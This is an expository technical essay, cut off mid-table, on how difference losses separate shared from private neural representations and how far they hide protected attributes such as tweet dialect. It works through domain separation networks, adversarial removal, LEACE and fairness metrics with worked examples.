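# Difference losses that separate shared from private representations, and whether they remove protected attributes

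## What shared and private representations are, and what it means to remove an attribute

A difference loss is a penalty in a neural network's training objective that grows with the overlap between two codes the network computes from each input. The shared code should hold what is common across all the data, and only this code goes to the classifier that performs the task. The private code should hold what is specific to one source of data or one group of people. *Domain Separation Networks* (Bousmalis, Trigeorgis and colleagues, 2016) popularized the idea as a way to train an image classifier on one kind of picture, such as synthetic renderings, so that it also works on another. Other researchers later used the penalty to keep sex, race or age out of the code from which a classifier makes decisions about people. Reducing the overlap between the codes is not the same as removing the attribute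 from the shared code, so the penalty's usefulness for this purpose depends on how far the first leads to the second.

### A running example: tweets, sentiment and dialect

In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) built a program that predicts whether a tweet's sentiment is positive or negative. Its encoder, a small recurrent network, reads the words in order and returns a vector of 300 numbers, called the tweet's representation, or code. A classifier then predicts the sentiment from the code alone.

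Each tweet also had a dialect label, African-American English or Standard American English, from a model in *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media* (Blodgett, Green and O'Connor, 2016). The researchers had no record of users' race, so they matched 59.2 million geolocated tweets to US Census areas of typically 600 to 3,000 people and fitted a model relating vocabulary to the racial make-up of the places people tweet from. The label is therefore an inference about language, based on neighbourhood demographics. Blodgett and colleagues note that not all African Americans speak the dialect and that some of its speakers are not African American. Elazar and Goldberg still use the label as a proxy for race, keeping only tweets for which the model's confidence was above 80%.

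Training on sentiment does not reward the encoder for recording dialect. To test whether its codes contain dialect anyway, one freezes the encoder, runs tweets through it, and trains a new classifier, called a probe, to predict dialect from the codes. An attacker is a probe chosen to recover the attribute as well as possible. Elazar and Goldberg balanced their data so that guessing would be right half the time. Their attacker was right 64.5% of the time, compared with 83.9% for a network trained on dialect from the start, so the sentiment encoder had lost some of the dialect signal but kept a good deal of it.

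The leakage is the 14.5 points above chance, a figure that means little without its baseline. If 70% of authors belong to one group, a probe can score 70% by ignoring the code and always predicting that group. *Fairness by Learning Orthogonal Disentangled Representations* (Sarhan, Navab and colleagues, 2020) therefore judges a probe by how close it comes to a predictor that always gives the majority label. Some papers instead report the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the probe scores a random member of one group above a random member of the other. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect.

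When an attribute is correlated with the task label, the label alone helps predict the attribute. Elazar and Goldberg also built skewed datasets, such as one in which one group wrote 80% of the positive tweets and 20% of the negative ones. Anyone who knows the sentiment of such a tweet can guess the group correctly 80% of the time without looking at the code. He, Li and colleagues (2026) call this imputation in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, and distinguish it from conditional leakage, which is what the code reveals about the attribute among examples with the same task label. To avoid this problem, Elazar and Goldberg trained and tested the attacker on balanced data. It still recovered dialect 73.5% of the time from the encoder trained on skewed tweets.

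### Private codes and fair predictions are separate aims

One reason to remove the attribute is that codes are stored and shared. Hospitals increasingly share embeddings of medical images instead of the images themselves, because embeddings are smaller and take less computation to work with. He and colleagues study a case in which a hospital releases codes of chest X-rays so that others can detect a collapsed lung, but the same codes may show that a patient has had a chest tube. A participating hospital could train a model to detect this using its own patients' records, then apply it to the other hospitals' codes. Removal here has to mean that nobody who holds the code can recover the attribute, whatever model they use. *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* (2018) warns that a later user may recover the attribute with a more powerful model than the one used to obscure the data.

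The other reason is fairness in the decisions a classifier makes from the code. Deleting the column that records race does little, since a postal code can stand in for it, and a tweet has no such column to delete. Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues (2024), in *10 Years of Fair Representations*, describe an arrangement that would serve both purposes. A trusted regulator with access to the sensitive data removes the sensitive information from the codes and gives them to a company, which can then train any model on them. They distinguish the two goals as "invariant representations" and "fair allocation".

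Fair allocation has several definitions. Write $y$ for the true label, $\hat y$ for the prediction and $z$ for the group. Demographic parity requires that both groups receive positive predictions at the same rate:

$$P(\hat y = 1 \mid z = 0) = P(\hat y = 1 \mid z = 1).$$

Equalized odds requires the same equality separately among the real positives and among the real negatives, as *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (2019) sets out:

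$$P(\hat y = 1 \mid y, z = 0) = P(\hat y = 1 \mid y, z = 1), \quad y \in \{0, 1\}.$$

The true positive rate gap is the absolute difference between two groups in the share of examples with $y = 1$ that a model predicts correctly. If a sentiment model recognises 80% of the happy tweets in one dialect and 60% in the other, the gap is 20 percentage points.

A code can reveal the protected group even when the model's predictions are fair. Shen, Han and colleagues (2022) found this in *Does Representational Fairness Imply Empirical Fairness?*, using a skewed selection of the same dialect tweets. Their fairness score is 100 minus the root mean square, across classes, of the gap between groups in true positive rate, measured in percentage points. Ordinary training scored 61.2. A method called Gate, which gives the model the group label as an input and balances the training data, scored 90.1, although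 a probe could predict the group from its code every time. The method with the least leakage had about the same fairness score, 88.1, and a probe could predict the group from its code 54.2% of the time, against a 50% baseline.

Recommender systems show a milder version. Vassøy, Kille and Langseth (2026), in *Exploring How Fair Model Representations Relate to Fair Recommendations*, trained film recommenders to hide gender and age. The lists of 40 films became nearly uninformative about the user (AUC close to 0.5), while probes on the codes still reached about 0.6. Some of that difference may come from weak measurement, since their neural classifiers missed faint patterns that were in the lists by construction. But a difference in this direction is expected, because recommendations computed from a code cannot reveal more than the code does and can easily reveal less. Vassøy and colleagues therefore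 treat leakage from the code as an upper limit on unequal treatment.

A method can also leak less about gender and still be less fair. Shen and colleagues compared eight methods on short biographies labelled with one of 28 professions. The method with the lowest leakage of gender (76.3%, against 98.0% for ordinary training) also had the lowest fairness score (84.3, against 85.1 for ordinary training). Across methods, the correlation between the two kinds of fairness was 0.072 on the tweets and −0.222 on the biographies. Eight methods is a small sample, and we cannot infer from a representation that leaks at 76.3% how one with no leakage would behave.

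Suppose positive and negative tweets are equally common in both dialects, and the code is a single bit that is 1 for half the tweets in each, so it reveals nothing about dialect. The bit agrees with the true sentiment 80% of the time in one dialect and 60% in the other. Any classifier that uses only this code satisfies demographic parity, but one that predicts sentiment directly from the bit has true positive rates of 0.8 and 0.6, which violates equalized odds. This is a counterexample to Elazar and Goldberg's argument, made in an appendix, that a code free of the attribute also guarantees equalized odds on balanced data. *Impossibility results for fair representations* (2021) proves more generally that no fixed representation can guarantee equalized odds for arbitrary tasks.

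### Four things "removed" can mean

Let $h_c$ be the shared code of an input and $h_p$ its private code, and let $H_c$ and $H_p$ be matrices whose rows are the codes of many inputs. The literature uses four different conditions, listed here from the weakest to the strongest in what they imply about the attribute.

| Property | Condition | What becomes impossible |
|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal | $H_c^\top H_p = 0$ | Predicting the private code from the shared code by linear regression without an intercept, on these inputs |
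| Uncorrelated | $\mathrm{Cov}(h_c, h_p) = 0$ | Predicting the private code from the shared code by any linear regression |
| Linearly guarded | $\mathrm{Cov}(h_c, z) = 0$ | Predicting the attribute with a linear probe |
| Independent | $P(z \mid h_c) = P(z)$ | Predicting the attribute with any probe |

The difference loss is the squared Frobenius norm of $H_c^\top H_p$, the sum of its squared entries, so it is zero exactly when the codes are orthogonal. Zero correlation is the same condition applied after subtracting each code's average. The two conditions are equivalent if either code averages to zero, but otherwise neither implies the other.

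Neither orthogonality nor independence between the shared and private codes is defined in terms of the attribute, and neither alone prevents a probe from recovering it from the shared code. If the private code is zero for every tweet, both conditions hold, but the shared code may still reveal the writer's dialect. The conditions limit dialect information in the shared code only to the extent that the private code carries that information in a suitable form. Sarhan and colleagues impose orthogonality (the table's top row) between their two codes "as a proxy for independence" (the bottom row).

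Linear guardedness is the first condition about the attribute itself. *LEACE* (2023) introduced a method for editing codes until they satisfy it. Under the paper's definition, no linear predictor of the attribute achieves a lower expected loss than the best constant guess, for any convex loss function, including the cross-entropy used in logistic regression. The paper proves that this is equivalent to every group having the same average code, and to zero covariance between the code and the group label. This makes the condition easy to check and enforce on the data at hand but, as He and colleagues point out, the guarantee does not automatically carry over to new data.

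Codes can have the same average in both groups and still reveal which group an author belongs to. Suppose each code is a single number, with half the tweets in one dialect at −1 and half at +1, and all the tweets in the other dialect at 0. Both averages are zero, and a logistic regression trained on these codes can do no better than a constant output. But a probe that squares the number first identifies every author's group. Even a hand-set threshold of 0.5 would classify three quarters of the tweets correctly if the groups were equally large. The definition does not cover this result because accuracy is not a convex loss. Only independence between the code and the group rules out all such probes, and the regulator in the example from Cerrato and colleagues would need it before giving the codes to a stranger.

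### Training against an adversary

The usual way to aim for independence is to train the encoder alongside an adversary, a classifier that predicts the attribute from the code. The encoder is trained both to support the task and to increase the adversary's error. In the tweet example, the adversary minimises its error on dialect, $L_{\text{adv}}$, while the encoder and sentiment classifier minimise $L_{\text{task}} - \lambda L_{\text{adv}}$, where $\lambda$ sets how much weight hiding dialect gets relative to the task. Elazar and Goldberg do this with a gradient reversal layer, which Ganin and Lempitsky published in 2015. The layer sits between the encoder and the adversary and passes the code forward unchanged. In the backward pass, it multiplies the gradient, the signal for how to change the weights to reduce the adversary's error, by $-\lambda$ before it reaches the encoder. The adversary's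 weights therefore move towards predicting dialect better, while the encoder's weights move towards making dialect harder to predict, and ordinary gradient descent can train all the parts together. Even if the adversary ends at chance accuracy, a new classifier trained on the finished codes may still predict the attribute. Bousmalis and colleagues use the same layer alongside their difference loss, with the source of the image as the attribute instead of dialect.

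### Where the split came from

The penalty predates its use in deep networks, and it was not originally meant to hide anything. *Factorized Orthogonal Latent Spaces* (Salzmann, Ek and colleagues, 2010) deals with data that comes in two views, such as a photograph of a person jogging and a motion-capture record of the jogger's joints. Its simplest illustration is a circle, where one view gives a point's horizontal position and the other its vertical position. Knowing one position narrows the other down to at most two values, so the views share some information, but each also has some of its own. A good model of the pair would have one shared coordinate and two private ones.

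Earlier methods had trouble finding such a split. Models with only a shared space mixed in information relevant to just one view. Models with private spaces usually started from canonical correlation analysis, which finds the directions in which two views agree most and readily picks up noise that happens to affect both. Salzmann and colleagues instead first filled the shared space from both views together and each private space from its own view, so everything in the data was stored at least twice. They solved this duplication by encouraging the spaces to be orthogonal. Their objective includes the squared Frobenius norm of the product of shared and private coordinates, and a similar term for each pair of private spaces, to penalize storing the same information in two places.

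They saw that the penalty also falls when coordinates shrink to zero. This was partly welcome, since they wanted superfluous dimensions to disappear, and they added a term that favours few dimensions. To stop the whole representation from vanishing, they added another term that keeps its total energy near that of the data. On jogging sequences, the resulting models estimated 3D poses more accurately than all the methods they compared. On walking sequences, a plain nearest-neighbour search did better once it used several neighbours, apparently because the training and test laps were almost the same. They did not try to recover private information from the shared space, since they had no reason to do so for pose estimation.

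In *Factorized Latent Spaces with Structured Sparsity*, also from 2010, Jia, Salzmann and Darrell separated shared from private dimensions without an orthogonality penalty. They objected that the earlier objective was non-convex and hard to optimise, that it lacked an efficient way to handle new inputs, and that the number of spaces grows exponentially with the number of views. In their model, all views draw on one set of latent dimensions, each through its own dictionary of weights. A sparsity penalty pushes whole columns of a view's dictionary to zero, so that the view no longer uses the corresponding dimensions. Dimensions that several views use are shared, and those that only one view uses are private. Training alternates between two convex problems, fitting the dictionaries with the latent values fixed and fitting the latent values with the dictionaries fixed. Mean squared error fell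 from 1.461 for the orthogonal model to 0.954 on the jogging data, and from 2.137 to 1.322 on the walking data.

*Manifold Relevance Determination*, a later paper on the same problem, objected that the 2010 regularizers were motivated more by necessity than by principle and added several extra parameters. Bousmalis and colleagues still carried the orthogonality penalty over into deep networks, along with a reconstruction loss to keep the private codes from becoming empty.

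## How domain separation networks penalise overlap between encoders

Bousmalis and colleagues work with two collections of images, a labelled one called the source domain and an unlabelled one called the target domain. In one test, the source is MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and the target is MNIST-M, which places the digits against random crops of colour photographs. The method assumes that the domains differ mainly in noise, resolution, lighting and colour, and have about the same mix of objects and set of labels.

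### The networks and the total loss

One shared encoder, $E_c$, turns images from both domains into shared codes, using the same weights for each. Each domain also has its own private encoder, $E_p$, which returns a private code of the same length. A decoder, $D$, receives the sum of the two codes and tries to redraw the image $x$. The classifier, $G$, receives only the shared code:

$$\hat x = D(E_c(x) + E_p(x)), \qquad \hat y = G(E_c(x)).$$

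In the MNIST network, each code has 100 numbers. After training, a user needs only the shared encoder and the classifier. A conference reviewer of Bousmalis and colleagues therefore wondered what the private codes contribute. They can help only indirectly, by changing what the shared encoder learns while all the networks train together on one total loss:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \alpha L_{\text{recon}} + \beta L_{\text{difference}} + \gamma L_{\text{similarity}}.$$

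The task loss is the usual classification loss, which is low when the classifier gives the correct label a high probability. Only source images contribute to it, because the target images have no labels. The difference loss has one term per domain, with $s$ for source and $t$ for target:

$$L_{\text{difference}} = \left\|H_c^{s\top} H_p^s\right\|_F^2 + \left\|H_c^{t\top} H_p^t\right\|_F^2.$$

### The difference loss for four images

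Each entry of $H_c^\top H_p$ is the product of one coordinate of the shared code and one coordinate of the private code, summed over the images in the batch. If both coordinates average zero, the entry is far from zero when they rise and fall together across the images, or when one rises as the other falls.

Take a batch of four images, each showing a 3 or a 7 on a coloured background.

| Image | Digit | Brightness | Hue |
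|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 (+1) | light (+1) | red (+1) |
| 2 | 3 (+1) | dark (−1) | blue (−1) |
| 3 | 7 (−1) | light (+1) | blue (−1) |
| 4 | 7 (−1) | dark (−1) | red (+1) |

Suppose the shared code records digit and brightness, and the private code records brightness and hue. The codes overlap, since both contain brightness:

$$H_c = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \\ -1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad H_p = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ -1 & -1 \\ 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad H_c^\top H_p = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 4 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

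The 4 is the sum of brightness multiplied by itself for each image, $1 + 1 + 1 + 1$. The products in the other entries cancel to 0. Squaring the entries and adding them gives a loss of 16.

If a second copy of the digit replaces brightness in the shared code, the code's rows become $(1, 1)$, $(1, 1)$, $(-1, -1)$ and $(-1, -1)$. Every entry of $H_c^\top H_p$ is then zero, and so is the loss, which does not penalise repeated information within a single code.

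The printed formula, $H_c^\top H_p$, is the right one for finding duplicated information. The same reviewer asked whether it should be $H_c H_p^\top$ instead, which would compare the two codes of each image directly. But suppose every image has the shared code $(b, 0)$ and the private code $(0, b)$, where $b$ is its brightness. Each code records brightness in full, yet $H_c H_p^\top$ is zero because the codes are at right angles for every pair of images. The duplication does produce an entry of 4 in $H_c^\top H_p$.

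### Which way the gradient pushes

The loss for one domain can also be written as the trace of $H_c^\top (H_p H_p^\top) H_c$. This is a quadratic expression in $H_c$, so its derivative has the same form as that of $ax^2$, which is $2ax$:

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial H_c}\left\|H_c^\top H_p\right\|_F^2 = 2 H_p H_p^\top H_c.$$

For image $i$, this means

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial h_{c,i}} = 2\sum_j \left(h_{p,i} \cdot h_{p,j}\right) h_{c,j}.$$

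Gradient descent pushes an image's shared code away from the shared codes of images with similar private codes, and towards those of images whose private codes point the opposite way. The image's own term in the sum pulls its shared code towards zero.

In the overlapping example, the gradient for image 1 is $(0, 8)$, so a descent step shrinks the brightness coordinate and leaves the digit coordinate unchanged. A step of size 0.05 on all four images changes every brightness value from ±1 to ±0.6 and lowers the loss from 16 to 5.76.

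The gradient for the private code has the same form, with the two matrices swapped, so the private code's brightness coordinate shrinks too. The difference loss is the same whichever code keeps brightness, so it can reach zero with brightness left only in the shared code.

### What the other terms prevent

Neither term of the difference loss contains the domain label, which only determines which private encoder processes an image and which term its codes enter. A shared coordinate that was +1 for every source image and −1 for every target image would reveal the domain completely, but it would add nothing to the penalty. In practice, the method subtracts each coordinate's average within each domain before computing the loss, so this coordinate would become zero everywhere.

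The similarity loss is the term that acts on domain information directly, because it compares the shared codes of source images with those of target images. Bousmalis and colleagues tested two versions in the published paper. One is the adversary with a gradient reversal layer described earlier. The other is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which needs no second classifier. It uses a kernel $\kappa$, a function that gives a high value to two codes that lie close together:

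$$L_{\text{MMD}} = \frac{1}{N_s^2}\sum_{i,j}\kappa(h^s_{c,i}, h^s_{c,j}) - \frac{2}{N_s N_t}\sum_{i,j}\kappa(h^s_{c,i}, h^t_{c,j}) + \frac{1}{N_t^2}\sum_{i,j}\kappa(h^t_{c,i}, h^t_{c,j}).$$

Here $N_s$ and $N_t$ are the numbers of source and target codes. The loss is positive when codes from the same domain are closer to each other than to codes from the other domain. With a suitable kernel and unlimited data, it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Identical distributions would make the shared code independent of the domain, which is the strongest of the four conditions introduced earlier, but a low loss on a small batch is much weaker evidence of this. A narrow kernel responds to fine differences between the distributions, and a wide one to coarse differences. Bousmalis and colleagues add together 19 kernels, with width parameters from $10^{-6}$ to $10^6$.

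The supplement to the preprint by Bousmalis and colleagues adds a third version, correlation regularisation:

$$L_{\text{CorReg}} = \left\|H_c^{s\top} H_c^s - H_c^{t\top} H_c^t\right\|_F^2.$$

It resembles the difference loss but has another purpose. It compares the covariances of the shared coordinates in the source and target. Two domains can have the same covariances and still differ in other ways.

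The reconstruction loss is there to keep the private codes from becoming empty or constant. For an image with $k$ pixels, it is

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}(x_i - \hat x_i)^2 - \frac{1}{k^2}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{k}(x_i - \hat x_i)\right)^2.$$

This is the variance of the errors across pixels. Bousmalis and colleagues call it scale-invariant, but its value does not change when a constant is added to every pixel. A decoder can therefore make an image uniformly too dark without increasing this loss, and neither code has to contain the exact overall brightness.

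The loss terms are meant to work together. The decoder needs the photographic background of an MNIST-M image to redraw the image, so the reconstruction loss keeps the background in at least one code. MNIST images have no such background, so the background reveals the domain, and the similarity loss discourages the shared code from including it, which leaves the private code. The difference loss discourages the two encoders from both storing the background or both storing the shape of the digit.

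Bousmalis and colleagues decoded the shared and private codes separately. For MNIST-M, the shared code produced digits much like those in MNIST, and the images separated cleanly into digit and background. The supplement describes the results for other pairs of domains as less clear. The decoded images show only what the decoder uses from each code, so a probe might still find traces of the background in the shared code.

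### What the code does that the formula leaves out

The preprint gives the difference loss without any preparation of the codes. The published version adds, in a footnote, that the matrices have zero mean and unit norm. The TensorFlow code released by Bousmalis and colleagues makes the procedure precise:

1. Subtract from each coordinate its average over the batch, separately for each domain.
2. Divide each image's code by its length, so that every code has length 1.
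3. Multiply the transposed private matrix by the shared matrix.
4. Square the entries and take their average, not their sum.

In the overlapping example, the coordinates already average zero and every code has length $\sqrt 2$. Dividing each code by its length reduces the entry of 4 to 2, which squares to 4. Averaging over the four entries gives a loss of 1, compared with 16 from the printed formula.

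The averaging makes the penalty much weaker for a given weight $\beta$. Two codes of 100 numbers each produce 10,000 entries, so summing the squares instead, with the same $\beta$, makes the penalty 10,000 times as strong. The published paper does not mention the averaging.

Dividing each code by its length prevents the encoders from lowering the penalty just by making all their codes smaller. It does not prevent the private encoder from giving every image the same code, which becomes zero when the average is subtracted. Because the division comes after centring and scales each image's code by a different factor, the loss no longer exactly measures covariance, and a loss of zero does not guarantee zero covariance.

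Centring answers an objection from another reviewer of Bousmalis and colleagues, who argued that the constraint would not work in modern deep networks, which often use ReLU units that replace negative values with zero. Two columns of non-negative numbers have a zero product only if, for every image, at least one of them has a zero. The MNIST encoders in the released code end in ReLU units, so the objection would apply to the printed formula without centring. But centring turns the columns $(1, 1, 0, 0)$ and $(1, 0, 1, 0)$, whose product is 1, into $(0.5, 0.5, -0.5, -0.5)$ and $(0.5, -0.5, 0.5, -0.5)$, whose product is zero. The reviewer also worried about dropout, which switches off random units during training, because the set of zeros would change at every step.

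These steps are easy to get wrong when moving the loss to another software library. In a PyTorch forum thread, *One of the variables needed for gradient computation has been modified by an inplace operation*, a user posted a version for text codes of 768 numbers. It subtracts the average correctly but then replaces each code with its length, instead of dividing by the length as the TensorFlow implementation does. This reduces each code to a single number, its distance from the average, so later comparisons can use only that distance. The error in the thread's title probably comes from the subtraction, because `-=` in PyTorch overwrites the original code, which the backward pass still needs. The same line in TensorFlow creates a new one. This is only one user's attempt, so it isn't evidence of how common the mistake is.

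### Weights and batch size

For networks with the adversarial or MMD similarity loss, Bousmalis and colleagues report reconstruction weights $\alpha$ from 0.01 to 0.15, difference weights $\beta$ from 0.05 to 0.075, and similarity weights $\gamma$ from 0.25 to 0.3. For traffic signs they kept $\alpha$ between 0.01 and 0.015. Correlation regularisation needed a much larger $\gamma$, from 20 to 100. The weights multiply losses on different scales, so a $\gamma$ several times as large as $\beta$ does not by itself give the similarity loss more influence.

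"Domain Separation Networks" chose its loss weights using a small set of labelled target images, 1,000 for each digit task, because it found no dependable way to choose them without target labels. In the fairness setting, someone choosing the difference-loss weight $\beta$ by task accuracy alone would have no reason to prefer a value that hides the attribute better.

Each training step uses 32 images from each domain. For the first 10,000 steps, only the task loss is active, so that the other losses do not disturb the classifier. The released code controls the reconstruction, difference and similarity losses with one coefficient.

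A batch of 32 is small for codes of 100 numbers, so the loss from one batch is a noisy measure of overlap, although the noise partly averages out over many training steps. If the codes point in random directions, a rough calculation puts the released loss at about 0.0033 for two unrelated codes and about 0.0043 when the private code is an exact copy of the shared one. The contrast is greater for codes that vary in fewer directions, and with ten directions the loss would be about four times as high for a copy as for an unrelated code.

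### From domains to protected attributes

To use the same scheme for a protected attribute, one replaces the two domains with two groups of people. In the tweet example, one private encoder would process African-American English and another Standard American English, while the shared encoder would process both. The adversary would predict dialect instead of the source of an image.

| | Domain separation | Hiding a protected attribute |
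|---|---|---|
| Inputs differ by | Collection, such as MNIST or MNIST-M | Group, such as dialect |
| Who supplies that label | Whoever assembled the collections | The people themselves, existing records or a model's estimate |
| Task labels | Source domain only | Usually both groups |
| What leaves the system | Predictions on target images | Predictions, or the shared codes themselves |

In domain separation, the label in the second row needs no annotation, since the researcher knows which collection each image came from. Group labels may be missing, sensitive or wrong. Errors in group labels directly affect the similarity loss and send inputs to the wrong private encoder. Without group labels, the researcher can still compute the difference loss between a shared encoder and a single private encoder, but nothing in the loss distinguishes dialect from the other information the two codes might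 divide between them.

With group labels, a designer can also use one private encoder for everyone and train it to predict the attribute. This choice affects what the difference loss can penalise. Suppose a shared coordinate is +1 for one dialect and −1 for the other. If each group has its own private encoder and its own term in the loss, centring within the group sets this coordinate to zero, so the penalty has no effect on it, as with the coordinate that revealed the domain. If there is a single private encoder and the batch contains both groups, the coordinate remains after centring, and the difference loss penalises it if the private code also encodes dialect linearly.

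Neither design requires a person's group at prediction time, because the shared encoder is the same for everyone. The private codes and the decoder should stay with whoever trained the system. Withholding them protects the information they contain but does not remove any information from the shared code.

The assumption that the two collections have a similar mix of labels is also harder to defend for groups of people. In Elazar and Goldberg's skewed tweets, 80% of one group's tweets are positive, compared with 20% of the other's. If the similarity loss made the shared codes identically distributed in both groups, any classifier using them would label the same share of each group's tweets as positive. That share would differ from the two true rates by at least 60 percentage points in total, so with groups of equal size, at least 30% of the predictions would be wrong.

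### Separating adapters instead of codes

Recent work applies the division between shared and private parts to large pretrained networks, which take a lot of compute to retrain in full. A low-rank adapter, or LoRA, leaves a layer's weight matrix $W$ fixed and learns a small correction $\Delta W = BA^\top$, where $B$ and $A$ are narrow matrices that together have far fewer adjustable numbers than $W$. Some systems train one shared adapter on all domains and another adapter for each domain $i$, with correction $\Delta W_i$. Takama, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Separating Shared and Domain-Specific LoRAs for Multi-Domain Learning*, point out that the shared adapter may still learn domain-specific information, and the domain-specific adapters may contribute nothing.

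Their solution uses a singular value decomposition, which ranks the output directions of $W$ by how strongly $W$ uses them. The strongest directions, accounting for 95% of the sum of the squared singular values, form one subspace. The remaining directions form another, typically with about half of all the dimensions. Projections $P_m$ and $P_n$ confine the shared adapter to the strong directions and the domain-specific adapters to the weak ones:

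$$h = Wx + P_m \Delta W x + P_n \Delta W_i x.$$

The difference loss discourages overlap, whereas these projections keep the outputs of the two adapters at right angles for every input, whatever the adapters learn. But $H_c H_p^\top$ measures this same kind of separation, and it was zero in the example where both codes recorded brightness in different coordinates. The two adapters can likewise encode the same fact in different subspaces, and the projections do not penalise this.

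The projections also don't prevent the domain-specific adapters from resembling one another. Takama and colleagues therefore add two losses on the matrices $B_i$. One encourages the columns of each matrix to be orthogonal and of length 1, and the other increases the distance between the subspaces of different domains. Both losses apply to the adapters' weights, not to the codes of particular inputs.

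They tested the method on a vision transformer pretrained on images, using three collections of videos labelled with human actions. With domain-specific adapters only in the last block, the projections changed accuracy from 92.69% to 92.88% on UCF101 and from 58.10% to 57.81% on Kinetics-400, and left HMDB51 at 66.05%. Adding the losses that separate the domains raised HMDB51 to 66.45% but lowered UCF101 to 91.74%. With both kinds of adapter in every layer, the projections reduced accuracy on all three collections, with the largest drop on Kinetics-400, from 61.05% to 58.32%. The model uses the shared and domain-specific adapters together to make predictions, so the method organises domain information but is not designed to hide it.

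## Theory: what zero overlap proves about hidden information

Under the right conditions, a difference loss of zero proves that no linear probe can recover a protected attribute from the shared code. Suppose the private code determines the attribute exactly through a linear formula, $z = w^\top h_p + w_0$, where $w$ contains one weight for each private coordinate and $w_0$ is a constant. Suppose also that the codes are centred and that the loss is zero over the whole population. The cross-covariance, which is the table of covariances between each shared coordinate and each private coordinate, then contains only zeros, and

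$$\mathrm{Cov}(h_c, z) = \mathrm{Cov}(h_c, h_p)\,w = 0.$$

The shared code is then linearly guarded, by the equivalence proved in *LEACE*. The argument holds when the private code contains the attribute linearly, the codes are centred, the overlap is exactly zero and the attacker is linear. If any of these conditions fails, the shared code can reveal the attribute.

### Why zero covariance stops linear probes

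The proof in *LEACE* takes a linear probe with output $a + v^\top h_c$ and any convex loss $\ell$. The average value of a convex function is never below its value at the average input. Within each group, therefore,

$$E\left[\ell(a + v^\top h_c, z) \mid z\right] \ge \ell\left(a + v^\top E[h_c \mid z],\, z\right).$$

If the covariance is zero, $E[h_c \mid z]$ is the same in every group. The right-hand side is then the loss of a probe that gives everyone the same output, so the weights $v$ cannot reduce the loss.

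The converse is easiest to see for logistic regression with two groups, labelled 0 and 1. Start from the best constant guess, $\pi$, which is the share of people with $z = 1$. The gradient of the expected loss with respect to the probe's weights is

$$E\left[(\pi - z)\,h_c\right] = -\mathrm{Cov}(h_c, z).$$

If any covariance is nonzero, a small step against this gradient gives a better probe than the constant. *LEACE* proves the same for any number of groups. For a continuous attribute, such as age in years, its guarantee holds only for squared error.

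Linear guardedness also means that every linear predictor has the same average output in each group. This does not guarantee demographic parity, which requires equal acceptance rates. The earlier code is −1 or +1 in one dialect and always 0 in the other, so a rule that accepts values above 0.5 accepts half of the first group and nobody in the second.

*LEACE* also reaches zero covariance directly, using the attribute labels and no private code. It rescales the code so that all directions have equal variance, removes the directions that covary with the attribute, and undoes the rescaling. He and colleagues note that this removes at most one direction when the attribute has two groups. The difference loss constrains the shared code more, because it penalises covariance with every private coordinate. If the private code also records a tweet's length, the penalty discourages the shared code from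 recording length, even when length helps predict sentiment.

### Private codes that lack the attribute

Even with a reconstruction loss, the private code can be empty, as described earlier, which makes the difference loss zero whatever the shared code contains. The decoder adds the two codes, so it can reconstruct the input from the shared code alone if that code contains everything needed. Both losses can then be at their minimum while the attribute is fully present in the shared code. Preventing this requires a loss term that involves the attribute, such as a similarity loss between groups or the loss of a classifier that predicts the attribute from the private code.

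A partly informative private code gives partial protection. Let $R^2$ be the share of the attribute's variance that linear regression on a code explains. When the covariance between the codes is exactly zero,

$$R^2(h_c) + R^2(h_p) \le 1.$$

If the private code explains 90% of the variance in the group label, the shared code can explain the other 10%. With groups of equal size, a single bit in the shared code can then match the label 66% of the time.

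A classifier that reads the attribute perfectly from the private code does not guarantee an $R^2$ of 1. Consider four equally common cases:

| Group $z$ | Private code | Shared code |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | 1 | 3 |
| +1 | 3 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | −3 |
| −1 | −3 | 1 |

The sign of the private code always gives the group. Both codes average zero, and their products add up to $3 - 3 + 3 - 3 = 0$, so the difference loss is zero. Yet the shared code averages 1 in one group and −1 in the other. A linear probe that predicts group +1 when the shared code is above 2 is right in three of the four cases. Linear regression on the private code explains only 80% of the attribute's variance, because members of the same group have different private codes, and the shared code explains the remaining 20%. A designer who checks only how accurately the private code classifies the group would miss the group information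 left in the shared code.

Scale matters as well when the loss is small but not zero. Suppose the shared code is $z$ itself, equal to +1 or −1, and the private code is $(u, 0.01z)$, where $u$ is an unrelated trait that is also +1 or −1. The private code contains the attribute linearly, with a weight of 100. But the covariance between the codes is only 0.01, and its square is 0.0001. In general,

$$\left\|\mathrm{Cov}(h_c, z)\right\| \le \left\|\mathrm{Cov}(h_c, h_p)\right\|_F \left\|w\right\|,$$

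so a small loss says little if reading the attribute from the private code takes large weights. Dividing each private code by its length does not help here, since $u$ already makes the length almost exactly 1.

### Codes that are not centred

Let the group label $z$ be 0 or 1, the private code be $z$, and the shared code be $1 - z$. One of the codes is zero for every person, so their product is always zero and the uncentred loss is zero. Yet a linear probe can predict the group perfectly from the shared code. With two people from each group, centring turns the codes into ±0.5 with opposite signs, so the products add up to −1 and the loss is 1. This kind of failure is plausible with ReLU outputs because they are often exactly zero.

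Even after centring, the released implementation of domain separation networks can miss a covariance because it divides each code by its length. Take the shared code from the table above, with values 3, −1, −3 and 1, and let the private code be exactly $z$. Dividing a single number by its length leaves only its sign. The products of the signs are 1, −1, 1 and −1, so the released loss is zero, although the true covariance is 1 and a linear probe can still predict $z$ correctly in three of the four cases. The division discards less information when codes have many coordinates.

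### Information in combinations of coordinates

Now suppose all the conditions on the codes hold and only the attacker changes. Let $z$ be the attribute and $r$ an unrelated trait, each equally likely to be +1 or −1. The private code is $z$. The shared code records $r$ and the product $rz$, which is +1 when the two signs match.

| $r$ | $z$ | Private code | Shared code $(r, rz)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
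| +1 | +1 | +1 | (+1, +1) |
| −1 | +1 | +1 | (−1, −1) |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | (+1, −1) |
| −1 | −1 | −1 | (−1, +1) |

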